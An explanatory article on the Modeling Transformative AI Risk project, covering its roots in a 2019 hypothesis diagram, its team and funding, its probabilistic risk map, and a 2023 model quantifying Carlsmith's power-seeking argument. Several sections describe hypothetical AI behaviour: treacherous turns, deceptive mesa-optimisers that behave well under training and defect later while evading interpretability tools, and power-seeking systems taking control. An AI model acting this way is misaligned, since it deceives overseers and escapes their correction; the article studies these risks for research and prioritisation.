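# The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project: its origins, its team and its place among efforts to map AI risk

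## What was MTAIR, and how did it grow out of a 2019 diagram?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) was a small research effort that began around 2020. It aimed to map the arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced AI in one connected diagram and then add probabilities to it. The group published a series of posts in 2021 and a summary report in 2022. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The group wrote mostly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for broadly human-level AI, which it treated as a precursor to transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

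Many people had argued in books, papers and blog posts that AI might end in catastrophe, but for different reasons. Some feared a single machine that pursues its own goal and outwits everyone who tries to stop it. Others worried that societies would hand more and more decisions to automated systems until nobody could take them back. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not affect the other, so two people could argue about "AI risk" at length without discussing the claim they disagreed on. The claims also depend on one another, but writers seldom explained how. For example, whether a machine will act like an agent affects whether it will try to redesign itself. Whether it can redesign itself affects how fast its abilities might grow, and fast growth leaves people less time to fix mistakes.

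*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (David Manheim, 2021) described the project as an attempt to map the hypotheses and cruxes in debates about AI catastrophe, and to convert the map into software that could take in probability estimates. A crux is a disputed question where a different answer would change the conclusion. A hypothesis map is a diagram whose boxes hold disputed claims and whose arrows show which claims bear on which others. The group had an earlier map to work from.

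### The 2019 diagram

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published that earlier map in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* on 15 August 2019 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"*, 2019). By "alignment" they meant making sure that an AI system dependably carries out its overseer's intentions, or at least tries to, and they acknowledged that different parts of the diagram used different senses.

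Cottier and Shah thought the field had plenty of arguments for AI risk, which recent talks and posts had helped clarify. They found much less on why anyone should favour one argument over another. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* was meant to help researchers find where they disagreed. Its diagram came with a written entry for each hypothesis, giving related reading and often a comment.

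Cottier and Shah did not try to cover everything, and they later named two rough criteria for including an idea. It had to connect closely with the problem of artificial systems optimising against humans, and somebody had to have explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They also left out premises that seemed important but that hardly anyone in AI safety disputed. These included orthogonality, the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of hard optimisation for an imperfect measure to favour the cases where the measure is wrong. These omissions make sense on a map of disagreement, but they mean that the diagram is not a full argument for AI risk, and a sceptic who rejects orthogonality, for example, will not find that objection on it.

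The boxes represent hypotheses, arguments, scenarios such as "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", and approaches to research such as "Foundational or 'deconfusion' research". The post has entries for fifteen hypotheses, all phrased as questions. In them, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. The table gives the questions in plainer words.

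| Hypothesis | Question |
|---|---|
| Agentive AGI? | Is a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent the best model of the first AGI? |
| Incentive for agentive AGI? | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other broadly superintelligent systems? |
| Modularity over integration? | Given equal resources, does a collection of separate modules outperform one integrated system? |
| Current AI R&D extrapolates to AI services? | Will AI still lack long-term goals, breadth and persistence as AI research becomes automated? |
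| Incidental agentive AGI? | Will agents arise by accident from something that people or AI systems build? |
| Convergent rationality? | Does a capable enough system come to pursue its objective as a rational agent? |
| Mesa-optimisation? | Will an optimisation process produce powerful optimisers in its turn? |
| Discontinuity to AGI? | Will capabilities grow explosively on the way to the first agentive AGI? |
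| Discontinuity from AGI? | Will they grow explosively after it? |
| Recursive self improvement? | Is one self-improving system more likely than automated research spread across many? |
| ML scales to AGI? | Can contemporary machine learning reach human level without fundamental changes? |
| Deep insights needed? | Does building an aligned AI take a much deeper understanding of intelligence? |
| Broad basin for corrigibility? | Will an AI that tries to help its overseer tend to correct errors in its own alignment? |
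| Inconspicuous failure? | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate? |
| Creeping failure? | Can small problems pile up into catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence? |

An arrow between two boxes stands for a flow of evidence or some other soft relation, not logical implication, so a "yes" at one box makes the next more plausible without proving it. Some arrows are labelled Yes, No or Defer, with reasoning beside them, and Cottier and Shah warned readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with that reasoning. "Defer" is for people who think a question is still too confused to answer.

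### One path through the diagram

One example is the question "Agentive AGI?". Classical AI theory gives some support for answering yes, and agency is still a working concept in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The case for answering no starts from how engineers build things. Cottier and Shah took it from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI may arrive as comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, with no single agent pursuing goals across all of them. Some people think this is probable but still expect agents, because agents might be more efficient or because people want to build them. The diagram gives that reply its own box, "Incentive for agentive AGI?".

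If the answer is yes, the next box is "Inconspicuous failure?", and Cottier and Shah thought that its answer depends significantly on the one about agents. If designers block one harmful course of action, a goal-directed system may take the nearest one they forgot to block. It may also have reason to behave well while it is weak and turn on its overseers once it is strong, which the literature calls a treacherous turn. If such failures give no warning, testing and repair come too late, and the path leads to an approach that the diagram labels "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", meaning something close to a mathematical guarantee before anyone switches the system on. Cottier and Shah associated this line of thought most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley.

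If the answer is instead no, failures are more likely to appear while people can still respond, and the path leads to "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go". So when two researchers disagree about whether to work on mathematical foundations or practical experiments, the source may be a disagreement several boxes earlier in the diagram, about what kind of thing the first AGI will be.

Other arrows affect this route. An explosive jump in capabilities would undermine correction by trial and error, which takes time. Corrigibility would make such correction more likely to work. A corrigible AI, in the sense used here, tries to help its overseer and to improve its picture of what the overseer wants. If small errors in such a system tend to shrink, feedback might suffice even for a powerful agent. An answer of "no" at the top of the path still leaves a risk. "Creeping failure?" covers a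 world in which each new use of AI is worthwhile on its own, but people come to depend on a complex system that can collapse or drift away from their values.

Cottier and Shah called the question about agents a strong crux, but conceded that nobody had formalised "goal-directed" and that some researchers wanted to defer the question for that reason. This is a weakness, because much of the diagram depends on the answer, and two people can both answer yes but mean different things.

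Two of the fifteen questions look different in 2026. In 2019 Cottier and Shah wrote that AI systems generally lacked broad capabilities, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* is entirely about general-purpose AI. Those general-purpose systems are still built with machine learning, which favours a yes to "ML scales to AGI?", although Cottier and Shah never settled how much change in method would count as a new paradigm. The other question is "Incentive for agentive AGI?". Companies now build and sell AI agents that carry a task through many steps, so a commercial incentive plainly exists. But the incentive is for agents that finish bounded tasks, and a collection of them may resemble Drexler's services more than the single unbounded agent in the 2019 question.

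### What readers found missing

One reader commented under the post that every hypothesis in the diagram concerned accidents, in which AI does something its makers did not intend. The diagram left out misuse, in which people direct a working system toward harm, and structural risk, in which AI makes another danger, such as nuclear war, worse. The reader thought this limit was defensible but wanted it stated more openly, because people often write "existential risk from AI" when they mean only accidents. Cottier agreed that other classes of risk deserved similar work and said that the choice of scope had partly reflected personal interests. Cottier also doubted that there was enough literature on misuse and structural risk to map, but allowed that this might be wrong. The reader agreed that there was less literature and that it had revealed fewer disagreements, but expected that a smaller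 map would still be worth having.

The same reader's other complaint was more serious, because it concerned the accident risks that the diagram did cover. People in the field disagree about whether AI developers will be careful by default, which is not a technical question. Shah had reportedly argued that institutions would fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The reader expected many people at MIRI to reply that developers would only patch the symptoms. Others would add that an institution would suffer only part of the harm from extinction and so has too little reason to prevent it. The answer matters to the feedback route in the example above, which depends on how far people can be relied on to correct course as well as on how easy that is technically. Cottier agreed that this was a crux and said that it would be good to expand in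 that direction.

A commenter asked why the diagram had no box for when AGI might arrive. Someone who expects it soon might choose to work on current machine learning because foundational research, whatever its merits, would take too long. Cottier answered that the authors had not tried to account fully for timelines, and had chosen what to include based on a mix of interest and importance.

Readers also questioned particular arrows. One asked why "Agentive AGI?" pointed to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically, rather than to the failure to load the intended goal into a system. Cottier was no longer certain of the original reason, but reconstructed one: competing with humans is a way of optimising against them, and goal-directedness makes it worse. Cottier added that the suggested link was too weak to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". Cottier and Shah had drawn the diagram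 in Google Drawings, where every added line made it harder to read, and had put their comments in a separate text because they lacked software that could embed them neatly.

In October 2021, a reader who had begun using the diagram as a rubric for analysing technology companies noticed that arrows were missing. "ML scales to AGI?" did not lead to the scenario with many powerful AIs. Comprehensive AI services did not lead to the feedback approach, although better tools would obviously help people correct course. The reader started to rebuild the diagram in a belief-network tool, a program that stores claims as linked probabilities and updates them together, planning to assign numbers and use the results to decide what to believe. But the reader then had second thoughts about reworking somebody else's old material without talking to them, and asked whether a more recent version existed.

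### From the diagram to MTAIR

By then MTAIR was already publishing one. In an earlier answer, in the exchange about timelines, Cottier mentioned working collaboratively on such maps in spare time, and knowing people who were preparing similar posts that would go in depth on timelines, discontinuity, paths to AGI and the nature of intelligence. The answer refers to a post by the user Gyrodiot on mapping AI risk arguments, evidently "Resources for AI Alignment Cartography" of 4 April 2020, so Cottier cannot have written it before that date. The description closely matches the list of instalments that Manheim gathered in 2021, which includes "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence", "Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence" and "Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities". Cottier wrote or co-wrote three of the later instalments. The work was therefore probably under way in 2020, a year or more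 before the introductory post of 16 August 2021.

The new map filled several of the gaps readers had pointed out. It had a part on the routes and enabling technologies that might lead to human-level AI, where the 2019 diagram had only the question of whether machine learning scales. The abstract of the 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, also lists reasoning by analogy, the effect of different kinds of safety research, and the possibility that high-level intelligence will be distributed and not agentive. Arrows were also given a more exact meaning, which the software needed for its calculations. An arrow now meant that information about the first item changes the probability of the second.

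The map covered misuse and competition at its end, among the ways things could go wrong. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, Daniel Eth and Sammy Martin (2021) included one case in which the technology works as designed but the people who control the leading project use it to cause an existential catastrophe, and another in which no system malfunctions but rivalry between groups destroys most of what people value. The feedback approach of 2019 became a component called "Correct course as we go", beside another for AI that its makers align ahead of time. In their account, the chance of catching an incorrigible system's misbehaviour depends on whether the system deceives people or seeks influence over them, and on how fast AI is progressing. In that part of the map, they did not include a separate factor for how careful the developers are, the crux that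 Cottier had agreed was missing from the first diagram.

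## Who built MTAIR, and who paid for it?

MTAIR began as a project called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) funded for one year. APL is a large research laboratory in Maryland that works mostly for the US government. The funding paid for APL staff to work on the project, and people from elsewhere joined as volunteers. One of the APL staff was Aryeh Englander, a mathematician and AI researcher who stayed with the project long after the first year. Englander later mentioned having led an AI forecasting project "for about a year", which was probably this one, since the subject and length match.

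The group's announcements give no start date. The best evidence is David Manheim's application for second-year funding, which Oliver Habryka, a grant-maker, quoted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on one round of that fund's grants. Manheim, who led the project with Englander and Daniel Eth, dated its second year to 2020–2021. If that year directly followed the first, APL's funding began in 2019 or at the start of 2020. The later part of that range is likelier, because Cottier and Shah did not publish the diagram that MTAIR built on until August 2019. But APL could have started a general forecasting project before anyone thought of extending the diagram, so the evidence supports no date more exact than "around 2020".

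APL declined to pay for a second year. Manheim did not explain why in the application, but wrote that the group would continue with a slightly different focus.

From then on, each backer supported particular people. Eth was a Research Scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, and FHI funded Eth's time. Englander remained an APL employee after the laboratory's own funding for MTAIR ended, and continued the work under a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, which APL had set up with the university's engineering school. The Long-Term Future Fund, which collected donations and made grants for work meant to protect humanity's long-term future, supported the other members outside APL. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grant-making body in the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most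 good with limited time and money.

### The 2021 grant

The Long-Term Future Fund awarded Manheim $80,000 for "Building understanding of the structure of risks from AI to inform prioritization". The grant was just under 5 per cent of a round of 27 grants worth $1,650,795, for which the fund gives a payout date of 2 April 2021. MTAIR's backers are not known to have published any other sum.

The application makes clear that the money was for MTAIR, although Habryka did not use that name. In it, Manheim described a project that had started as a collaboration between researchers at several institutions, including FHI and APL. He was now leading it with Eth, with help from Sammy Martin. The application listed seven collaborators: Manheim, Martin, Ben Cottier, Issa Rice, Ross Gruetzemacher, Jérémy Perret and Alexis Carlier. Most of them had other work or lacked funding that would let them concentrate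 on AI safety. An even split would have given each about $11,400, so for most of them MTAIR can only have been a part-time job.

Manheim set two goals for the year. The first was to refine the group's model of the uncertainties behind different AI risks and explain it in posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. The second was to question AI safety experts in a structured way about individual uncertainties and how they combine to create risk, and to publish the results with an interactive probabilistic model. Manheim argued that individual researchers outside the group were not doing this kind of cataloguing, and that it would make some unclear arguments suitable for academic study.

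Most of Habryka's case for the grant was about Manheim. Habryka quoted at length from the report on an earlier grant to Manheim, made in August 2019. The passage praised Manheim's judgement and cited a doctorate in public policy and decision theory from the RAND Corporation, work with two teams studying biological risks, and a paper on Goodhart's Law with Scott Garrabrant. Manheim was also a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predictions. Habryka cared most that Manheim reasoned in public, where others could respond, and wrote that the 2019 grant would probably not have gone ahead without that record. The passage also says that Habryka was "not excited about the specific project", which refers to Manheim's 2019 proposal, not to MTAIR.

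Habryka separately stated some doubts about MTAIR. The proposal seemed "quite high-level and vague", and Habryka was especially hesitant about unfocused proposals for teams that large. But Habryka had seen the work of a good number of the members and thought the group promising. Habryka thought the grant would most likely give several promising researchers more time and resources to think about AI risk without much constraint. This modest expectation was much more about the people than the map. The Long-Term Future Fund was in effect giving capable people some free time in the hope that they would find something useful to do.

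The group met the first of Manheim's goals within months, when it began publishing its posts in August 2021. Work on the second was slower. In a comment that year, Englander wrote that the team had not done much of the quantitative part or the formal questioning of experts, and that quite a few areas of the map needed more study because every member was busy with other parts. Englander added that the project would accept more funding or interns.

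Eth was one of the fund's three guest managers for that round, along with Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen. According to a recusal note above the report on Manheim's grant, Eth and Gooen took no part in the vote or the final discussion, but there is no reason in the note for either recusal. Recusals were common in that round, and managers also stood aside from grants to Rethink Priorities, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and two individual applicants.

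### Who did the work

In August 2021 the group listed sixteen members. Seven had formed the original APL team: Englander, Randy Saunders, Joe Bernstein, Lauren Ice, Sam Barham, Julie Marble and Seth Weiner. The other nine were the seven people named in the grant application, plus Eth and Jaime Sevilla.

Different members built different parts of the map, and the people who worked on each part wrote the post about it, so the bylines in the series Manheim assembled are a fair guide to who built what.

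| Post | Authors |
|---|---|
| Introduction | David Manheim, Aryeh Englander |
| Analogies and general priors on intelligence | Issa Rice, Sammy Martin |
| Paths to high-level machine intelligence | Daniel Eth |
| Takeoff speeds and discontinuities | Sammy Martin, Daniel Eth |
| Risks from learned optimization | Ben Cottier |
| The impact of safety agendas | Ben Cottier |
| Failure modes of high-level machine intelligence | Ben Cottier, Daniel Eth, Sammy Martin |
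| Elicitation (gathering experts' judgements) | David Manheim |

Six people wrote all eight posts. Eth also led the work of joining the parts into one model, which the bylines do not reflect.

Englander is the only APL employee among the six. APL paid for the first year, but people from outside the laboratory wrote nearly all the public material. The other six APL members may have done more than this suggests, since the posts came out after APL's funding ended and some of the laboratory's early work may survive in parts that others later wrote up.

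The 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, has seven authors: the six people who wrote the posts (Cottier, Englander, Eth, Manheim, Martin and Rice) and Sam Clarke, who was not on the 2021 list. Gruetzemacher, Perret, Carlier, Sevilla and everyone from APL except Englander, ten of the sixteen people on that list, are missing. None of the ten had written a post, so their absence probably reflects who did the writing and is weak evidence that anyone had left the project.

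Shah gave feedback on the project and the posts, but the group did not list Shah as a member, so Cottier is the only person who worked on both the 2019 diagram and MTAIR. Helen Toner, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all worked on AI policy or forecasting, also commented on the work, as did Ashley Llorens, who had left APL for Microsoft.

### What became of the funders and the team

Two of the four supporting bodies have since closed. One was FHI, which was run by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the long-term dangers of AI. It shut on 16 April 2024 after 19 years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024).

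The Long-Term Future Fund also closed, in 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of the outgoing managers explained that few other funders had made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several now ran large programmes. The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable than judging applications.

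The manager's third reason was that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, had been legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity responsible for the fund. The 2021 grant for MTAIR, a loose group spread over several institutions, went to an individual, Manheim. Such a group has no legal entity of its own, and many larger funders would find it awkward to support.

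EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a narrower focus on AI. The outgoing managers set aside about $0.9 million of the remaining money for it and planned to distribute the other $2.8 million or so themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka had started. Small, early projects on AI risk can therefore still apply for money, but not to the fund that backed MTAIR. FHI and the Long-Term Future Fund have both closed, and there is no sign that either was still paying for MTAIR at the time.

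Several members had moved on to other work well before then. Manheim had planned to work with FHI, but FHI could not pay for Manheim's time. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported a separate $70,000 grant to cover six months of Manheim's salary. The grant was for work on biological risks and policy and for setting up ALTER, a new organisation in Israel. The grant description does not mention MTAIR.

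Martin worked on forecasting catastrophic risks from AI at the Transformative Futures Institute, and in 2025 joined Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Martin's job there is to find projects worth funding on AI safety and other global risks, which is close to Manheim's stated purpose for the map in 2021, helping people set priorities. Cottier later did research at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI and that Sevilla helped to found. *Portfolio of Issa Rice* lists AI Watch, a website that tracks the people, organisations and research agendas in AI safety.

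Englander's later work stayed closest to MTAIR. While still at APL, Englander began a doctorate in information systems at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, on how to analyse risks and decisions under extreme uncertainty, especially existential risks from advanced AI. Englander had also talked with the team behind Analytica, the commercial software MTAIR used for its models, and found them very interested in the project. Corporate modelling software is expensive, and Englander suggested that such companies might give non-profits a discount or even help them directly.

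*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), the project's latest known output, presents a numerical model built in Analytica as part of MTAIR. Englander listed its authors as Martin, Englander and Lonnie Chrisman, but not Manheim, Eth, Cottier or Rice. Chrisman works for Lumina, the company that makes Analytica. A comment under the article describes a workshop on the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment, so at least one person was still presenting the work and collecting criticism after the article appeared.

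There is no known announcement that MTAIR has ended or begun a new phase. A different team has since taken up the idea under the name AMTAIR. In the *Preface* to a thesis on that project, the author thanks Manheim, Clarke, Englander and their collaborators for showing that formal modelling of AI risk arguments "was possible, even if arduously manual". The past tense suggests that the author regarded MTAIR's own work as finished, though this is an outsider's view. The only known outputs after the 2022 report date from 2023, so MTAIR is best described as dormant.

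## What did the team produce, and did it yield numbers?

MTAIR first produced a large map without numbers, then a much smaller numerical model. The team published the map in 2021 as a series of eight posts, which it condensed into its 2022 report. For the numerical model, which followed in 2023, the team quantified an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and most of its own map still has no numbers.

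The team had planned to quantify the map itself. They would first draw the claims and their connections, then collect probabilities from experts and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Software would pick a random value for each uncertain quantity, based on those probabilities, and work out what happens. It would do this thousands of times, and the share of runs that ended in catastrophe would be the estimate of its probability. The team wanted to use this method to estimate when HLMI might arrive, how likely each kind of catastrophe was, and how much a given safety strategy would help. Users would be able to replace an expert's number with their own. Even people who distrusted the overall estimates could see, for example, how the case for a strategy changed if hardware improved faster.

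In 2021, when the quantitative part was still mostly a plan, Englander mentioned that the team had built a dashboard where users could enter numbers. The posts had not shown the dashboard because they dealt mostly with the map. A year later, the abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* described an initial version of software that "can incorporate probability estimates", but it gave no estimates.

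### How the map works

Each node in the Analytica map is either a variable, meaning a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity, or a module, which opens to show a smaller map inside. Small square nodes combine others with AND, OR or NOT. An arrow between two nodes stands only for a change in probability, so the first need not cause the second. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Martin and Eth gave an example in which the expected date of HLMI influences the number of breakthroughs still needed to build it. Someone who learned that HLMI was close should conclude that few breakthroughs remained, even though the early date does not remove any.

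The map's arrows can never lead back to where they started. This lets the software calculate each node after the nodes it depends on, but it rules out feedback loops. For instance, AI might raise economic output before HLMI arrives, which would pay for more AI research. The team acknowledged that the map could not show this. The map reduces an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, to a single claim that holds under certain conditions.

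The team's own example of a chain of arrows starts with whether HLMI will behave like an agent. If the software drew a "yes" in one run of a finished model, it would become more plausible that the system tries to modify itself or design successors. Another draw would settle whether such redesign is feasible, and a second "yes" would raise the chance of a very fast takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence). A fast takeoff would raise the chance of catastrophe in that run. Two people who disagree about the catastrophe could follow the chain back to find which link they disagree on.

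### From hardware to catastrophe

The map begins with inputs such as hardware. The computing power available to an HLMI project is its budget divided by the price of computing. That price falls until the end of Moore's law, the long trend of packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips, and then changes at a new, uncertain rate. The budget starts in 2021 at that of the most expensive AI project up to then. It eventually grows with the world economy, unless companies race or a government builds HLMI itself. For a large government project, the team assumed a budget of about 1 per cent of the richest country's GDP, in line with the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

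Another input is analogies with human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. Each offers evidence on how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level. The team separated the truth of a claim from its relevance to AI. For example, biologists might establish that intelligence rose quickly during human evolution, but this matters only to the extent that such a rise is more likely if AI is easy to improve than if it is hard.

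These inputs feed the part of the map about HLMI, which the team defined as machines that can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks humans do, or quickly learn to. Several routes might lead to HLMI, including current deep learning, simulated evolution and emulating a whole human brain. Each needs enough hardware and the right software, and the main estimate uses the date of whichever route succeeds first. The team noticed that this method has two opposite biases. Using the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select an estimate that is too early, but dating each route by the last of its requirements to be met tends to select one that is too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither.

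Martin and Eth described takeoff with four outputs. They filled these in for a generic sceptic and three well-known writers on the subject: Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Robin Hanson, an economist.

| Output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI, without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
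| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| HLMI spread over many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows that the map is useful for telling similar views apart. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but they disagree about whether AI will jump suddenly beforehand and whether one project will end up far ahead. Putting probabilities on these outputs was much harder. The chance of a sudden jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs remain, and Martin and Eth could offer only rough ranges, such as 0 to 2 new paradigms and 0 to 9 smaller breakthroughs for "few". They had not settled what counted as a fundamental breakthrough.

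The module on learned optimisation covers a different danger, that training produces a system with the wrong goal. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) illustrates this with a program that learns to solve mazes in which every door, including the exit, is red. The program may become very good at finding red doors but fail when the exit is another colour. A learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal is a mesa-optimiser. In Cottier's module, HLMI fails in this way if it contains a mesa-optimiser whose goal matches the intended one only in training, if the mismatch is dangerous, and if the overseers fail to stop deployment.

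Deception affects the last two conditions. Cottier compared a deceptive system to an employee on trial who works hard until the job is secure and then slacks off. Such a system is dangerous, and its overseers are less likely to notice the danger in time. Cottier allowed that research on looking inside AI systems could help detect deception, but could also make detection harder, because a deceptive system may exploit weaknesses in the tools. Failure to detect deception makes HLMI harder to correct, which raises the chance that people cannot repair their mistakes as they go.

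The two final outputs differ in whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. In the one the team called "catastrophically misaligned HLMI", a project or coalition has such a lead, and its interests would bring about an existential catastrophe. Nobody knows how large the lead must be. In *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, Cottier, Eth and Martin used half of world GDP as an upper bound, because a project that large would have taken over most of the world "without firing a shot". Much less might be enough, because people have seized countries through political manipulation without first owning most of the wealth.

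"Loss of control" covers worlds where nobody gets that far ahead. Many HLMI systems might pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want until civilisation cannot recover, or influence-seeking systems might collectively take power. This output also includes ruinous rivalry between human groups. Cottier, Eth and Martin admitted that their logic was too binary here because it left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned systems.

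### Asking the experts

The team thought it would be a mistake to start by asking experts for probabilities. If researchers understand "mesa-optimiser" differently, they will be answering different questions when asked whether mesa-optimisers will emerge. People who have never worried about the problem may be unable to answer, so the replies would come mostly from people who already worry about it. Manheim, Gruetzemacher and Marble therefore worked on ways to find out how experts understood the concepts.

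The team's main method was pile sorting, which they adapted from sociology and anthropology. A participant receives cards with terms from AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful, explaining why. The participant can add cards, or copy one that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards go together and whether other experts would agree. Each session produces piles and notes, which the team planned to compare across experts. They had not worked out how to summarise the results except in long written discussions.

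By late 2021 the team had tried the method only on its own members. There is no known report of a later session with an outside expert. The abstract of the 2022 report mentions "engagement with experts", but this may refer to researchers' feedback on drafts and posts, which Manheim had described as a form of elicitation. No one is known to have filled in the probabilities for the full map, though *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later attempt to automate this kind of work.

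### Carlsmith's argument in numbers

Martin, Englander and Chrisman based the 2023 model on an argument that already had numbers. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the case for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced capabilities, can plan and is strategically aware, meaning that it understands how to gain and keep power in the real world.

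| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
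| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 added a note raising the estimate to more than 10 per cent. The 2023 model uses the original figures.

Carlsmith's argument covers much less ground than the 2021 map. He wrote that he was less focused than some on extremely rapid gains in capability, self-improvement and domination by a single actor, subjects to which the MTAIR team had given whole modules. The new model therefore could not test much of the map.

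Its authors added judgements from reviewers whom Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked to assess Carlsmith's report. A few reviewers did not accept the six-part breakdown, so the model has no total for them. The others disagreed widely on when APS systems would be feasible, but most thought that a complete takeover would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

The model can also add "meta-uncertainty", which replaces each single probability with a range. To get the range, the authors converted the reviewers' answers to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fitted a normal distribution, and converted back so that every value stayed between 0 and 1. The results in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* depend heavily on which options a user selects.

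| Setting | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's estimates, no meta-uncertainty | 5% |
| Reviewers' estimates, no meta-uncertainty | Median 9.15% |
| Reviewers' medians with the spread between reviewers, first graph | 10% chance that it exceeds 17%, 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
| The same kind of spread, later graph | Median below 1%, 10% chance that it exceeds 15% |
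| Carlsmith's estimates, most meta-uncertainty shown | Median about 0.75% |

The authors took the later graph to mean that half of experts would put the risk below 1 per cent. This is doubtful, because the model draws each of the six answers independently. It can combine one reviewer's view of timelines with another's view of takeover, so the graph shows totals that no reviewer gave. The drop from 9.15 per cent probably comes mainly from how added uncertainty affects the median of a product.

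The article warmly recommends Analytica, which Chrisman's employer sells. That is a reason to discount the praise, though anyone can check the arithmetic. The article also cites a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan. AI risk is a harder case because none of Carlsmith's six premises has a precedent.

### Why more uncertainty seemed to lower the risk

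The pseudonymous writer Froolow had earlier added uncertainty to Carlsmith's six estimates in the article "'Dissolving' AI Risk" and found that the risk fell. The 2023 model reproduces the effect. As meta-uncertainty rises, the median falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent.

A smaller example shows what is going on. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and a forecaster gives each a 50 per cent chance. The risk is 25 per cent. Now suppose the forecaster thinks that the right figure for each is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. The four possible combinations give risks of 4, 16, 16 and 64 per cent. The median has dropped to 16 per cent, but the mean is still 25 per cent. The general rule is

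E[*xy*] = E[*x*]E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For independent quantities the covariance is zero, so the mean of the product is just the product of the means.

For most decisions the mean matters most, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe averaged over all the uncertainties. In the 2023 model the mean falls only slightly, and it falls because the authors held the median of each input fixed. Widening a log-odds distribution around a fixed median pulls its mean towards one half, and four of Carlsmith's six figures are above one half. When the authors held the means fixed instead, the overall mean did not change.

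The effect on the median also reverses if survival requires several things to go right. Suppose that humanity survives only if two safeguards both work, each with a 50 per cent chance. The risk is then 75 per cent. With the same uncertainty as before, the median risk rises to 84 per cent and the mean stays at 75. This reversal requires a different argument about how the world works, not just a rewording of Carlsmith's premises in the negative. Nate Soares of MIRI, for example, thinks that many things must all go right because any one of many AI developers could cause a catastrophe. Others reply that humanity has usually come through past dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions.

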